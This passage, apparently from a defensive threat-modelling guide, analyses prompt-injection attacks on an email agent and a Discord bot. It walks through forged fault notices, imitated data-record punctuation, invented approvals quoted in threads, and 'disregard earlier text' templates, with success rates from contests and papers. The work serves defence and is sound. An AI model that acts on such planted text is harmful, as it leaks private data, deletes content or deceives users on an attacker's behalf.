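If each try has a 1% chance of success and the attacker gets 100 independent tries, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50% at the 69th try.

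| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A claim that an agent resists 99% of attacks therefore means little unless the owner also knows how many tries an attacker can make.

### Why real tries are not independent

The formula assumes that p is the same for every try, but agents differ. Suppose half of all email agents fall for a certain trick 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who tries 100 times against one randomly chosen agent has only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, because half of the agents never fall for the trick.

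Resending the same message is less effective than trying different ones. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured repeated attempts on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model. Ten attempts gave a 99.6% chance of at least one success, but only 93.6% if the attacker kept resending one prompt. The attempts were otherwise close to independent. The result may not apply to stronger models, because this one was so easy to mislead that attackers had an 86% chance of succeeding within three attempts.

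Attackers can use each response to improve their next message. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested this on agents that browse the web. Prepared attacks succeeded on 0.49% of 1,024 tasks against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and on 2.05% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5. The researchers then adapted the attack to each agent and allowed up to 64 attempts per task. This raised the success rate to 65% against GPT-5.5 and 31% against Sonnet 5. At the original rates, 64 independent attempts would have succeeded on 27% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 73% against Sonnet 5.

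The formula's estimate was much too low for GPT-5.5 and much too high for Sonnet 5, and it ranked the two models in the wrong order. Adaptation evidently helped the attacker a great deal against GPT-5.5. Against Sonnet 5, all 64 attempts failed on a large share of the tasks.

Repeated attacks can also change how the target behaves. After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began skipping emails as probable injection attempts, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, Fiu wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An agent that receives a single hostile email in a quiet inbox would have no such history to make it suspicious.

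With indirect injection, the number of messages an attacker sends also differs from the number of tries they get. If Kit plants 20 posts and a moderator asks for one clean-up, the model may read all 20 in the same context. That is closer to one try than to 20, and Kit has to wait for another clean-up to try again.

### Rate limits and bans

A rate limit slows an attacker down, but how much depends on how easily they can get another identity. If the Inbox Agent handles at most three emails a day from each address, 100 tries take 34 days from one address, or one day from 34 addresses.

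Bans can have a larger effect. Suppose each direct request to the Server Bot has a 1% chance of success, and moderators ban the account after one in ten failures. With q as the chance of a ban after a failure, an attacker who keeps going until something happens succeeds before being banned with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)q) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099) ≈ 9%

That is far below the 63% for 100 unrestricted tries. But an attacker who uses ten accounts in turn reaches about 62%. Making new members wait a week before they can use the bot would therefore make the ban much more effective.

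In Irarrázaval's challenge, nobody had obtained the secret after 6,000 attempts on Fiu, an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short set of security instructions (Willison, 2026). If the attempts had been independent and equally good, the success rate would be below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. At 0.05%, an attacker with 1,000 tries would still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts were also far from equal, since Fiu skipped some of the emails and most of the attacks Irarrázaval saw were one-shot. Willison is impressed by the result but still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

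The failed attacks also cost $500 in model usage and led Google to suspend the email account, which took Irarrázaval three days to get back. For the lighting firm, three days without a mailbox might be worse than many successful injections.

### LLMail-Inject

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues ran a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant (*LLMail-Inject*, 2025). Each entrant wrote the subject and body of an email. A simulated user then made a fixed request, such as a summary of recent mail. The attack succeeded if the assistant sent a particular text to a particular address, which the user had not requested. Teams competed for $10,000, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025).

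The entrants knew more than most strangers would. The organisers told them how the assistant retrieved emails, what counted as success and how the defences worked, but withheld the system prompt, the exact markers that separated emails from instructions, and the name of the sending tool. Failed attempts carried no penalty. Entrants never saw the assistant's reply, but the website showed them which stages each attempt had passed. That is much more feedback than an attacker would get from a mailbox that never replies. Even so, one successful team said that not seeing the model's output was a major obstacle that forced extensive trial and error.

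There were four retrieval levels:

| Level | What the user asked for | Where the attacker's email was |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary of the two latest emails | Always included, in second place |
| 2 | A summary of the ten latest emails | Always included, in the middle |
| 3 | Information about a named project | Included only if it ranked among the ten most relevant emails |
| 4 | Information about a quarterly budget | As in level 3, but the assistant also had to send out a profit forecast from another email |

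The organisers tested four defences separately and then together. Prompt Shield is a Microsoft classifier that looks for attacks in text. TaskTracker examines a model's internal activity for signs that outside text has diverted it from its task. The LLM judge is another language model that the organisers instructed to flag injections. Spotlighting marks the text of emails so that the model can distinguish it from instructions.

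The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025, with 621 registered participants and 370,724 submissions. A second phase in March and April 2025, with stronger defences, brought in another 218 participants and 90,916 submissions. In the main phase, attempts dropped out as follows:

| Stage reached | Submissions | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 | |
| Assistant retrieved the email | 362,000 | 98% |
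| No defence detected it | 180,000 | 50% |
| Assistant called the sending tool | 7,200 | 4% |
| Recipient was correct | 6,100 | 85% |
| Text was correct | 3,000 | 49% |

About 0.8% of submissions succeeded at every step. The hardest step was writing an email that escaped detection and still made the assistant act. Of the 183,000 submissions that a defence detected, 19% triggered the sending tool, compared with 4% of those that escaped detection. Retrieval looks easier in these results than it would be for a stranger, because two levels guaranteed that the email would be retrieved and entrants knew the search topics for the others.

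The 0.8% figure is a poor estimate of a determined attacker's chances because some submissions only tested the defences and teams reused methods that had worked. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore report the share of teams that eventually solved a problem they attempted. At level 4, against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams beat the text classifier, 32% beat the judge and 17% beat all the defences together. In the second phase, nobody beat all the defences together on that model. The organisers had changed several defences at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

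Teams that succeeded in the main phase first failed an average of 89 times against the classifier, 159 times against TaskTracker and 506 times against the judge. For the classifier, the standard deviation was 426, nearly five times the average, so a minority of teams must have needed far more tries than the rest. Independent tries with one fixed success rate would have given a standard deviation close to the average. Experience also helped. One leading team reported that once it had an email structure that worked, a language model could produce a successful variant every 10 to 15 tries.

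### From the contest's models to those of 2026

The contest used GPT-4o-mini and Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, two 2024 models that are weak by 2026 standards. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the contest's attacks on other models, 58% succeeded against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 23% against GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting. These rates can't be compared with the 0.8%, because in the replays an unauthorised tool call counted as a success.

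GPT-5.4 also wrote 500 new emails based on techniques from the contest. Of these, 90 (18%) worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) worked against GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the emails that failed, so an adaptive attacker could probably do better.

A newer contest supports the same conclusion. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks covered tool use, coding and computer control, so the figures don't apply directly to an email agent.

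Wu and colleagues attacked 63 email applications running on six models and got every one to leak a planted private email. This took an average of 1.84 tries across all the models and 2.40 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fiu withstood 6,000 attempts in the same year, but it had a stronger model and instructions that named the secret file as off limits. Wu and colleagues had also designed their attack specifically for email agents. A success rate is therefore specific to the attack, model and instructions, so an owner can't assume that a low rate from a contest applies to their own agent.

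### The attacker row for both systems

Attacks on the Inbox Agent are partly interactive because it sends replies, so its owner should not record the attacker as blind. The Server Bot's owner should record direct requests and planted posts separately, because Kit can repeat a request at will but depends on a moderator each time the bot reads a planted post.

| Attacker's powers | Inbox Agent | Server Bot |
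|---|---|---|
| Knows | The address, that software answers and roughly how it works; assume they can learn the instructions | The same about the software, plus everything visible in the channels |
| Controls | The content and timing of their own emails, including attachments and links | Their own posts, files and display name |
| Sees | Replies, bounces and requests for their links; no deletions or internal drafts | The bot's public answers and any posts that disappear |
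| Can repeat | From as many addresses as they can create, until the provider or staff intervene; without limit on a copy | Direct requests until a rate limit or ban, then from new accounts; planted posts only when the bot reads them |
| Excluded | Access to weights, training data, tools, devices or staff accounts; a hostile owner | Access to weights, training data, tools, devices or moderator accounts; a hostile owner |

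## Work out how a message can change the agent's actions

Suppose an outsider wants the Inbox Agent to send them other customers' bookings. They could tell it to. They could report a fault in the mailbox and say that the repair involves copying the bookings to another address. They could include text in their email that looks like the start of a second email, in which the manager asks for the copies. Or they could mention that the manager has already agreed.

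These emails change only M(t), the mailbox content in the context, and leave the software, the system prompt and the employee's request unchanged. The model is then wrong about whose instructions count, what condition the system is in, who wrote a piece of text, or what the owner has allowed. The threat model should record these four errors separately, because a defence against one may not prevent another.

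An owner can look for these mechanisms by starting with a harmful tool call and listing what would justify it. The Inbox Agent might be right to send those bookings if an employee had asked for them, a repair required them, or the manager had requested or approved them. If an outsider can type any of these claims into text that the agent reads, that claim belongs in the mechanism row.

### An instruction that competes with the owner's

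In the best-known form of prompt injection, a stranger emails the lighting firm and orders its agent to forward the firm's bookings. When an employee asks the agent to summarise new mail, the model has both the employee's request and the stranger's order in its context. The attack works only if the model acts on the stranger's order.

Wu and colleagues call this instruction takeover and say it usually fails because the order is unrelated to the summary the employee wanted and openly describes something harmful, which developers train models to refuse. They tried four standard templates on test agents: the bare order, the order set off by special characters, the order with a demand to disregard earlier text, and the order after a fake notice that the original task was finished. Success rates ranged from 4.58% for the bare order to 8.13% for the demand to disregard earlier text. The templates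 worked in 5 of 320 attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 38 of 320 against DeepSeek-V3.2.

Those rates are for fixed wording. As the *BrowseSafe++* tests showed, attackers who revise their messages can do much better.

A stranger's order can also look like ordinary work. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash handed over email records in response to such an order. "Please cancel my booking" is another example, and whether the Inbox Agent should follow it depends on whose booking it is.

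### A false report about the state of the system

The attack that Wu and colleagues designed themselves leaves the employee's request in place and gives the model a false reason to do something else first. In their account, the model infers the condition of the mailbox from the text it has, then chooses an action in the light of that condition. With C(t) as the context, P the system prompt, I the user's instruction and Ω the available tools,

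E(t) = Φ(C(t))

a(t) = π(P, I, M(t), E(t), Ω)

E(t) is the inferred condition, such as "working normally" or "full", and Φ is the model's reading of the context. π is the process of choosing the action a(t). The mail server doesn't supply E(t). A real error message from the server and a stranger's imitation both reach the model as text, and the toolkits that Wu and colleagues tested did not check such text against the server's records.

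The attack email contains a forged technical notice, such as a warning that the mailbox is full, and a story that presents the action the attacker wants as the way to handle the fault under a supposed policy. For example, the story may present deleting mail as a way to free up space, or forwarding private mail as a way to diagnose a delivery problem. Once the "repair" is done, the agent goes back to the employee's request.

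### The 480 trials

DeepSeek-R1, an open model, wrote the attack emails from a stated goal and reference material on mail-server messages. The four goals were leaking private mail, sending phishing messages to the victim's contacts, showing the user false text, and filling the mailbox with drafts or deleting mail. For each combination of goal and target model, the researchers ran each of five emails on four agent frameworks (software kits for building agents). With six target models, that made 480 trials.

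The attack succeeded in 353 trials (73.54%). It worked most often when the goal was to show the user false text (79.17%) and least often when the goal was to send phishing messages (67.50%).

Some of the comparison attacks did better than the four templates. A language model given only the goal reached 14.38%, and one told to write as an email administrator reached 22.50%. TAP, the best of the methods that refine an attack offline, reached 33.13%.

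The gap between 33% and 74% probably overstates the advantage of false reports. The researchers had TAP refine its emails against Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, and then sent them unchanged to models from 2025 and 2026. An attacker who refined orders against a current model might do considerably better. The 480 trials also used only 120 different emails, so they are not fully independent.

To find out which part of the email mattered, Wu and colleagues removed each part in turn. Researchers call this an ablation.

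| Model | Full attack | Without the forged notice | Without the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.50% | 21.25% | 33.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.00% | 15.00% | 31.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.50% | 10.00% | 25.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.00% | 33.75% | 55.00% |
| Qwen3.5 | 78.75% | 28.75% | 48.75% |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.50% | 30.00% | 48.75% |
| All six | 73.54% | 23.13% | 40.42% |

Removing the forged notice weakened the attack more on every model. The remaining administrative story, with no fault behind it, succeeded about as often as the emails written in an administrator's voice (23.13% against 22.50%). An official tone evidently helps a little, but most of the attack's effect comes from the false fault. Some models apparently inferred the "repair" from the notice alone.

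### Why the other 127 trials failed

In 27 of the failed trials the model questioned or ignored the forged notice, in 21 it took in the notice but did not accept the proposed repair, and in 16 it refused outright. The model itself therefore resisted the attack in 64 of the 480 trials, about 13%.

The remaining 63 failures are less reassuring, because some of these attacks might succeed against a model that is better at using tools. In 12 trials, the agent asked for confirmation or further authorisation, which Wu and colleagues attribute to how an owner deploys the agent. In 25, the agent started on the attacker's task but did only part of it, chose the wrong tool or filled in the wrong details. In 14, the agent's behaviour didn't meet the test for success, and in the other 12, a tool was missing or the software crashed.

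### What the reasoning traces can show

For all 353 successful attacks, two annotators read the reasoning that the model wrote out before it acted. They concluded that in every case the model had treated the forged fault as real and as blocking the user's task, and had performed the attacker's action to fix it. Wu and colleagues present this as support for their explanation.

This is weak support. The email describes both the fault and the repair, so a model that complies would be expected to mention them, whether it was misled about the mailbox or just repeated the reason given with an order. The annotators applied this test only to successful attacks, settled disagreements by discussion, and did not look for the same pattern in other kinds of successful attack. A model's written reasoning also may not match what produced its action.

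The ablations are better evidence because the researchers changed the email and measured the result. They also show that the explanation is incomplete, since nearly a quarter of the attacks worked without a forged notice. The researchers' defence compares such claims with the server's records and also blocks actions that the user's task doesn't justify. It stopped all the attacks, but that doesn't show which check mattered.

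### The 63 applications

In the same paper, Wu and colleagues also tested applications that other people had built. They searched GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers publish software and models, for combinations of words related to email, agents and language models. They found 104 candidates and kept the 63 that they could install, connect to a test mailbox and run through the task. This time, the goal of every attack was to leak a planted private email.

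Every application leaked it with each of the six models on Gmail, a total of 378 combinations. With GPT-5.2, the attack also worked on all 492 compatible combinations of application and mail service, across ten services. The paper reports a total of 870, but this counts the 63 tests of GPT-5.2 on Gmail twice, so there were 807 different combinations.

The average of 1.84 emails per success on Gmail means that about 54% of the emails worked, compared with 77% for the same goal in the controlled trials. An email was therefore less likely to work against the published applications than against the test agents, but the attack eventually succeeded against every application.

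These results are only partial evidence about email agents in general. Most of the sampled applications were established projects, with 50 of the 63 having both an official website or similar page and a history of numbered releases. The median project had 5,323 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, but stars measure visibility, and a project with 100,000 of them may have earned few for its email features. A keyword search on two code-sharing sites also favours software that anyone can download, so we can infer little from it about the assistants that large mail providers build into their own products, which may have checks that the public never sees.

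The 63 results also aren't independent, because the applications ran on the same six models and none of them checked the mailbox's real state. Six of the applications require a user to confirm sensitive actions. The paper counts these as hijacked too, but doesn't explain how the private email got past the confirmation step.

The researchers reported the problem to 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged it, including the makers of all four frameworks. The reports led to 16 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, none of which had a fix at the time of publication. The finding gives the Inbox Agent's owner good reason to assume that a downloaded email agent has this weakness until a test shows otherwise.

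### A forged data field

When a tool returns an email, the software puts it into a record with labelled fields, such as sender, subject and body. Punctuation such as quotation marks and braces shows where each field begins and ends. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that an attacker can imitate this punctuation inside the body, so that the model mistakes part of the body for a separate record with a different sender.

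An ordinary program that follows the rules would find only one email in this record, because the software escapes any quotation marks in the body (marks them as plain text) before passing the record on. A model predicts from patterns instead of applying such rules, so text that looks like a record may affect its output as a real record would.

Choi and colleagues express the difference from an ordinary injected instruction in two lines. Let I be the instructions, T the data that the tool vouches for, U the text that outsiders wrote, and A the attacker's addition to U:

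Injected instruction: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

Injected data: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

With injected data, the model behaves as if the tool itself had supplied the attacker's text. The agent still does what its user asked, but relies on a false fact. For example, an employee might tell the Inbox Agent to act only on price changes from the manager. The agent could follow that rule and still apply a stranger's price change, because it attributes the stranger's text to the manager.

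To measure how often models misread the punctuation, the researchers asked six of them questions such as who had written the first comment in a record. On records in JSON, a common data format, attacks got the model to return the attacker's data between 31.3% (Gemini 3 Pro) and 43.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the time. On web-page data, the range was 33.3% to 100%. The imitation didn't have to be accurate to fool GPT-5.2, against which curly quotation marks and even dollar signs worked about as well as escaped quotation marks. Completeness mattered more, since fake fields that did not form a whole record succeeded only 11.8% to 20.0% of the time.

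Even without an attack, the six models answered only 81% to 85% of the JSON questions correctly.

Choi and colleagues then tested a complete agent running on GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, Slack, banking and travel. Their data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time, while AgentDojo's own instruction attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the new attacks, because developers have had time to train against AgentDojo's attacks, which have been public since 2024, but nobody had yet trained against the new ones.

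### Forged fields in real products

The researchers also attacked products that people use. They sent a message to email accounts connected to ChatGPT and Claude, and its body contained a fake record that named another person as the sender. When the user asked who had sent the message, the agent named that person. In a Slack workspace connected to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, an ordinary member's post made the agent attribute sensitive remarks to the channel's administrator.

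These two demonstrations are the closest to the running systems, and they show a false answer, not a harmful action. The paper gives no success rate for either.

Attacks on other products did lead to harmful actions. Three browser agents pressed a "Buy Now" button because a planted product review contained a fake button with the real button's number. Three programming agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, ran a stranger's command that seemed to come from a project's maintainer. They also accepted a harmful code change after reading a fake record of a review they had never carried out. When a product asked its user for approval, the request either gave too little detail or repeated the false account. The browser attack failed against OpenAI's Atlas, which gives each element on a page a random label that an attacker can't easily guess.

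The attacker has to know how the software lays out its records. For Slack, the agent displays the layout in its output. For the email connections in ChatGPT and Claude, which run on the companies' servers, the researchers had to get the model to reveal it. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News, a security news site, that a company's larger and smaller models tend to share a layout, so an attacker can get it from whichever is easier to trick. He also said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack but his team had heard of no fix. The site found no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

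Email authentication can't catch this forgery because the false sender exists only in the body, so the stranger's email may correctly pass DMARC for the stranger's own domain. On Discord, checking fixed IDs protects the Server Bot only if ordinary code makes the check, since a member could type a moderator's ID into a fake message. Discord itself shows the false name when a member copies a display name, whereas with a forged field the platform's record is correct and the model misreads it.

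An attacker can also supply a false value without imitating any punctuation. A stranger might write that the lamp supplier has a new address for orders, and the agent might use that address the next time an employee asks it to order lamps. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that keep information between requests, describes this broader kind of attack, in which the agent carries out the steps its user intended but uses a value the attacker chose, such as the account that receives a transfer.

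### A false claim of permission

The claim that the manager agreed to share the bookings is a different sort of lie. It contains no order or forged record, and it might be true in another email. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. An agent will turn down honest claims if it ignores the statement and pay dishonest ones if it accepts it.

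They analyse such cases with contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the conditions for passing it on. The Inbox Agent may send the school secretary her own booking because she is both the customer and the recipient. Sending her another school's booking would need that school's consent or some other permission, and an attacker can claim that this permission exists.

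The researchers first built 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to reply or merely said that an automatic reply would be fine. Meta's injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two versions apart, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

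Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, also received the emails, with a request that allowed it only to read and summarise them. It replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission and 49.8% of those that didn't. The false claim added only about four percentage points because the model was already sending unauthorised replies without it.

### Iterated permission claims against Claude Sonnet 4.6

Unrevised emails succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 0.67% of cases. In the main experiment, a second copy of the model acted as the attacker in 150 scenarios. It wrote an email, a judge explained how close the target had come to replying, and the attacker tried again, with up to three runs of 15 attempts per scenario. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, and the attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases.

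The most common method was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread. Claude tended to treat a sender's statement that the user had agreed as the sender's claim, but it treated the same permission as an instruction from the user when it appeared in what looked like the user's own words. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding in 92.6% of cases against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

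These attackers knew more than a stranger usually would, because they had the target's system prompt and the judge's comments on why each attempt had failed. The 61.4% and the transfer results are therefore more relevant to the lighting firm than the 96.7%, though the attacks behind them also used the system prompt.

That system prompt also made the task easier by telling the agent to send email whenever this was "appropriate" and not to ask the user first. Any unauthorised email counted as a success, and many scenarios required only an acknowledgement, so the experiment doesn't show that Claude would have sent a customer list as readily.

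The attacker did less well when it could use only arguments, such as the harm a delay might cause, and could not falsely claim permission. Arguments alone rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker succeeded in 79.0% of scenarios against GPT-5.2, but it sometimes broke the rule and claimed permission anyway, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't treat the figure as a firm measurement.

An agent can also treat permission for one request as permission for another, even when nobody has lied to it. In another test, a colleague's email contained a request that the agent's user had authorised and a request to write to somebody outside the organisation, which the user had not authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside email in 6% of scenarios, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. Telling the agent that outside messages needed approval reduced the rate to 12% for GPT-5.2 and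 to zero for the other two. The Inbox Agent's owner should therefore write down what the agent may not do, as well as what it may.

### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some honest requests. The proof is short. Suppose a customer writes that the manager has approved a discount. In one situation this is true, and in another the customer made it up, but after every check available to the agent the two look exactly alike. Let p be the probability that the agent grants the discount. Because it has the same information in both situations, p must be the same in both, so

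(chance of granting the false claim) + (chance of refusing the true one) = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of these errors therefore has a probability of 50% or more. An agent that always responds to the same text in the same way will make one of them every time.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't establish the paper's broadest claim, that an adversary can "always construct" a context in which a blocked action looks legitimate. The proof assumes that two indistinguishable situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge in an appendix that they have not shown this for every deployment, and that further verification can remove the ambiguity. They predict that such cases will become more common as agents gain autonomy, which is plausible.

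The lighting firm can remove many of these cases. If the manager gives approvals only through the firm's own login, and the agent ignores approvals that appear anywhere else, a real approval no longer looks like an invented one. The agent could also search the sent mail for the message that a customer quotes, or ask the manager. These checks take time and make the agent somewhat less autonomous. They also won't help with claims that nobody at the firm can verify, such as a customer's claim that an event will be cancelled unless the firm answers immediately.

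The proof also says nothing about what each error costs. Suppose a share r of such claims are false, that granting a false one costs H, and that refusing a true one costs L. The expected cost per claim is

r × p × H + (1 − r) × (1 − p) × L

If 1% of the claims are false, granting them makes sense only when H is less than 99 times L. Confirming that some lights are free easily meets that condition, but sending out the customer list almost certainly doesn't. Refusing every unverified request for the list is consistent with the proof, though it means refusing a few honest ones. The share of false claims may rise once attackers learn which claims work.

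The 96.7% result doesn't support the impossibility claim either. The most common trick was a forged message from the user, which an agent with access to the sent mail could have checked. The experiment shows that leading models often accept such a message without checking it. The impossibility claim does hold for an agent that must act alone on statements it can't verify, but an owner can often avoid building such an agent.

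### OpenAI's comparison with social engineering

In March 2026, OpenAI claimed that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through deception and pressure. A few years earlier, according to the company, an attacker could put direct orders to AI agents in a Wikipedia article, and models would often follow them. OpenAI reproduces a more elaborate attack email from 2025. The attacker told the assistant to extract an employee's name and address, presented this as part of a restructuring, and falsely claimed that the assistant had "full authorization" to do it. OpenAI says that detecting such an email is like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

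The company gives no counts to support the trend, and the only success rate it reports is for that one email. The experiments are consistent with the trend in one respect, because Wu and colleagues' false fault reports and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's invented approvals worked far better than bare orders.

Asking whether a sensible employee would fall for a message is a good test for false reports and false permissions, but it will miss forged fields. A person who opened an email containing forged fields in an ordinary mail program would see one message from a stranger, with some odd punctuation in the middle.

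### The mechanism row for both systems

Most of this evidence comes from email. The evidence for chat platforms is the Slack demonstration and the simulated Slack tasks in AgentDojo, so the Server Bot's entries for false reports and false permission are inferences from how email agents behaved. The success rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the four mechanisms. One message can use several mechanisms at once.

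| Mechanism | Inbox Agent | Server Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Competing instruction | A stranger orders the agent to forward or delete mail, or makes an ordinary-looking request about someone else's booking | Kit asks for a rival's posts to be deleted, or plants the order in a post that the bot reads during a moderator's clean-up |
| False report about the system | An imitation fault notice presents forwarding or deleting mail as a repair | An imitation Discord notice presents deleting the rival's posts as a repair |
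| Forged data field | Part of an email's body passes for a separate email from the manager or a supplier | Part of a post passes for a separate message from a moderator |
| False claim of permission | A quoted thread contains an approval that the manager never gave | A post mentions that the moderators have already agreed to the deletion |

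## Trace what a misled agent can disclose, send or delete

To fill in the harm row, the owner assumes that every entry in the mechanism row works and lists what the agent's tools could then do. For example, a stranger who emails the Inbox Agent and tells it to delete the firm's bookings will fail even if the model follows the instruction, because the agent has no tool for deleting mail. The same stranger may succeed in getting copies of the bookings.

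### Sources, sinks and the paths between them

Source and sink analysis is an old method of tracing paths through software, from the places where outsiders' text enters (sources) to the actions that do harm if an outsider steers them (sinks). OpenAI applies it to ChatGPT, on the principle that an attacker needs both a source and a sink.

The sources are already in the list of everyone whose text reaches the agent. To find the sinks, the owner considers, for each tool, what would happen if a stranger chose the arguments. Writing to stored memory is also a sink, though its effects come later. Some sinks aren't tools. For example, a chat program that displays the model's answer may load an image from an address in it, and no tool call will appear in the log.

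The owner then works backwards from each sink. The Inbox Agent can send a stranger the bookings only if they are in its context. It must search the mailbox to get them there, and a stranger's text can prompt that search.

*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated this tracing for agents connected to many services. For every tool, a language model recorded the preconditions (what the tool needs before it can run), the effects and the possible harms. It linked one tool to another wherever an effect of the first could meet a precondition of the second, then started from a harmful tool and followed the links backwards. In one example, an agent reads a document, looks up a contact, finds a file, exports it and emails it. The agent has permission for every step, but together the steps send an internal report outside the company.

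They tested 250 scenarios on each of four models in a simulation with 914 tools. Harm followed in 7.6% of scenarios with Claude Opus 4.8 and 31.6% with GLM-5.2, with the other two models in between. These are not success rates for hostile messages, because prompt injection was only one of twelve possible causes of harm. The method is still useful for a system with four tools, where an owner can do it on paper:

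| System | Source | Step in between | Sink | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox Agent | New enquiry | Search for other customers' bookings | Reply to the sender | A stranger gets the bookings |
| Inbox Agent | Contact form | Search for customers' addresses | Email to new recipients | Customers get a false invoice from the firm |
| Inbox Agent | Forwarded email | None | Answer to an employee | The employee acts on a false claim |
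| Server Bot | Kit's planted post | A moderator asks for a clean-up | Deletion | A rival's posts disappear |
| Server Bot | Kit's question | Search of the moderators' channel | Public answer | Members read a private discussion |

### The confused deputy

Every step in that table would pass an access check. Discord would refuse if Kit tried to delete a rival's posts, because Kit doesn't have permission. The Server Bot does, so Discord deletes the posts when the bot sends the request. Discord checks whether the bot may delete messages, but not on whose behalf it is acting, so the bot is a confused deputy, like the Inbox Agent.

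In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) compares a hostile email to a program with few privileges that reaches protected files by calling a more privileged program. He argues that an email from outside an organisation should not be able to draw on data from inside it.

That rule is too strict for the lighting firm. The Inbox Agent had to read two other customers' bookings to tell the school secretary whether the spotlights were free. The firm wants the agent to use those bookings to answer her email without revealing them. A permission to search the mailbox can't allow one and block the other, because both begin with the same search.

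A misled agent can also get another agent to act for it. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, researchers at the security company Zenity got the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to put a tablet in the shopping cart of a signed-in Amazon account. OpenAI's safety measures stopped the agent from completing the purchase, but the researchers then had it ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, which completed it. If another bot on the Discord server accepts commands from the Server Bot, the owner should add that bot's powers to the list of sinks.

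### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The Inbox Agent needs all three to do its job. The Server Bot reads untrusted posts and answers in public, so it has all three if its account can also read a private channel, such as the moderators'.

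Willison writes that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent with this combination. Later evidence is mixed, because the results for Fiu differed from those for the applications that Wu and colleagues tested.

His list of 14 earlier cases, dating from April 2023 to February 2025, is more persuasive. It includes products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. He says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. Even companies that train their own models evidently found this quicker than making the model resist being misled.

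UT Austin points out that the task often requires one of the three capabilities, so the owner has to cut a different one. An agent that answers enquiries from the public must be able to read untrusted content and reply. For the Inbox Agent, access to private data is therefore the easiest capability to narrow.

The trifecta describes only theft, so an owner who uses it as the whole threat model will miss other harms. For example, Kit can get a rival's posts deleted without any private data or outside communication. Theft does deserve the most attention in one respect, because disclosure can't be undone, whereas a deleted file can be restored from a backup. The same slides emphasise this difference. For the Server Bot, deletion is also permanent unless the owner keeps copies of the posts.

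### Replies, new recipients and shared channels

The simplest way for data to leave is in the agent's reply. If a stranger persuades the Inbox Agent to include other customers' bookings in its answer, the log shows an enquiry and a reply to its sender. A rule against writing to unknown addresses won't help, because the agent is answering an email. Email also has an optional Reply-To header that lets a sender direct replies to a different address. If the firm's software uses that header without checking it, an attacker could show a real customer's address, ask for "my booking" and have the reply sent elsewhere.

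If the agent can choose any recipient, an attacker can also use it to write to the firm's customers. A false invoice from the real mailbox would pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC because the firm's own server sent it. Wu and colleagues included this kind of phishing among the goals in their trials. In Zenity's WhatsApp demonstration, the researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden text on the sign-up page led it to send the same message to every contact in the user's account, none of whom had ever used Atlas or visited the page.

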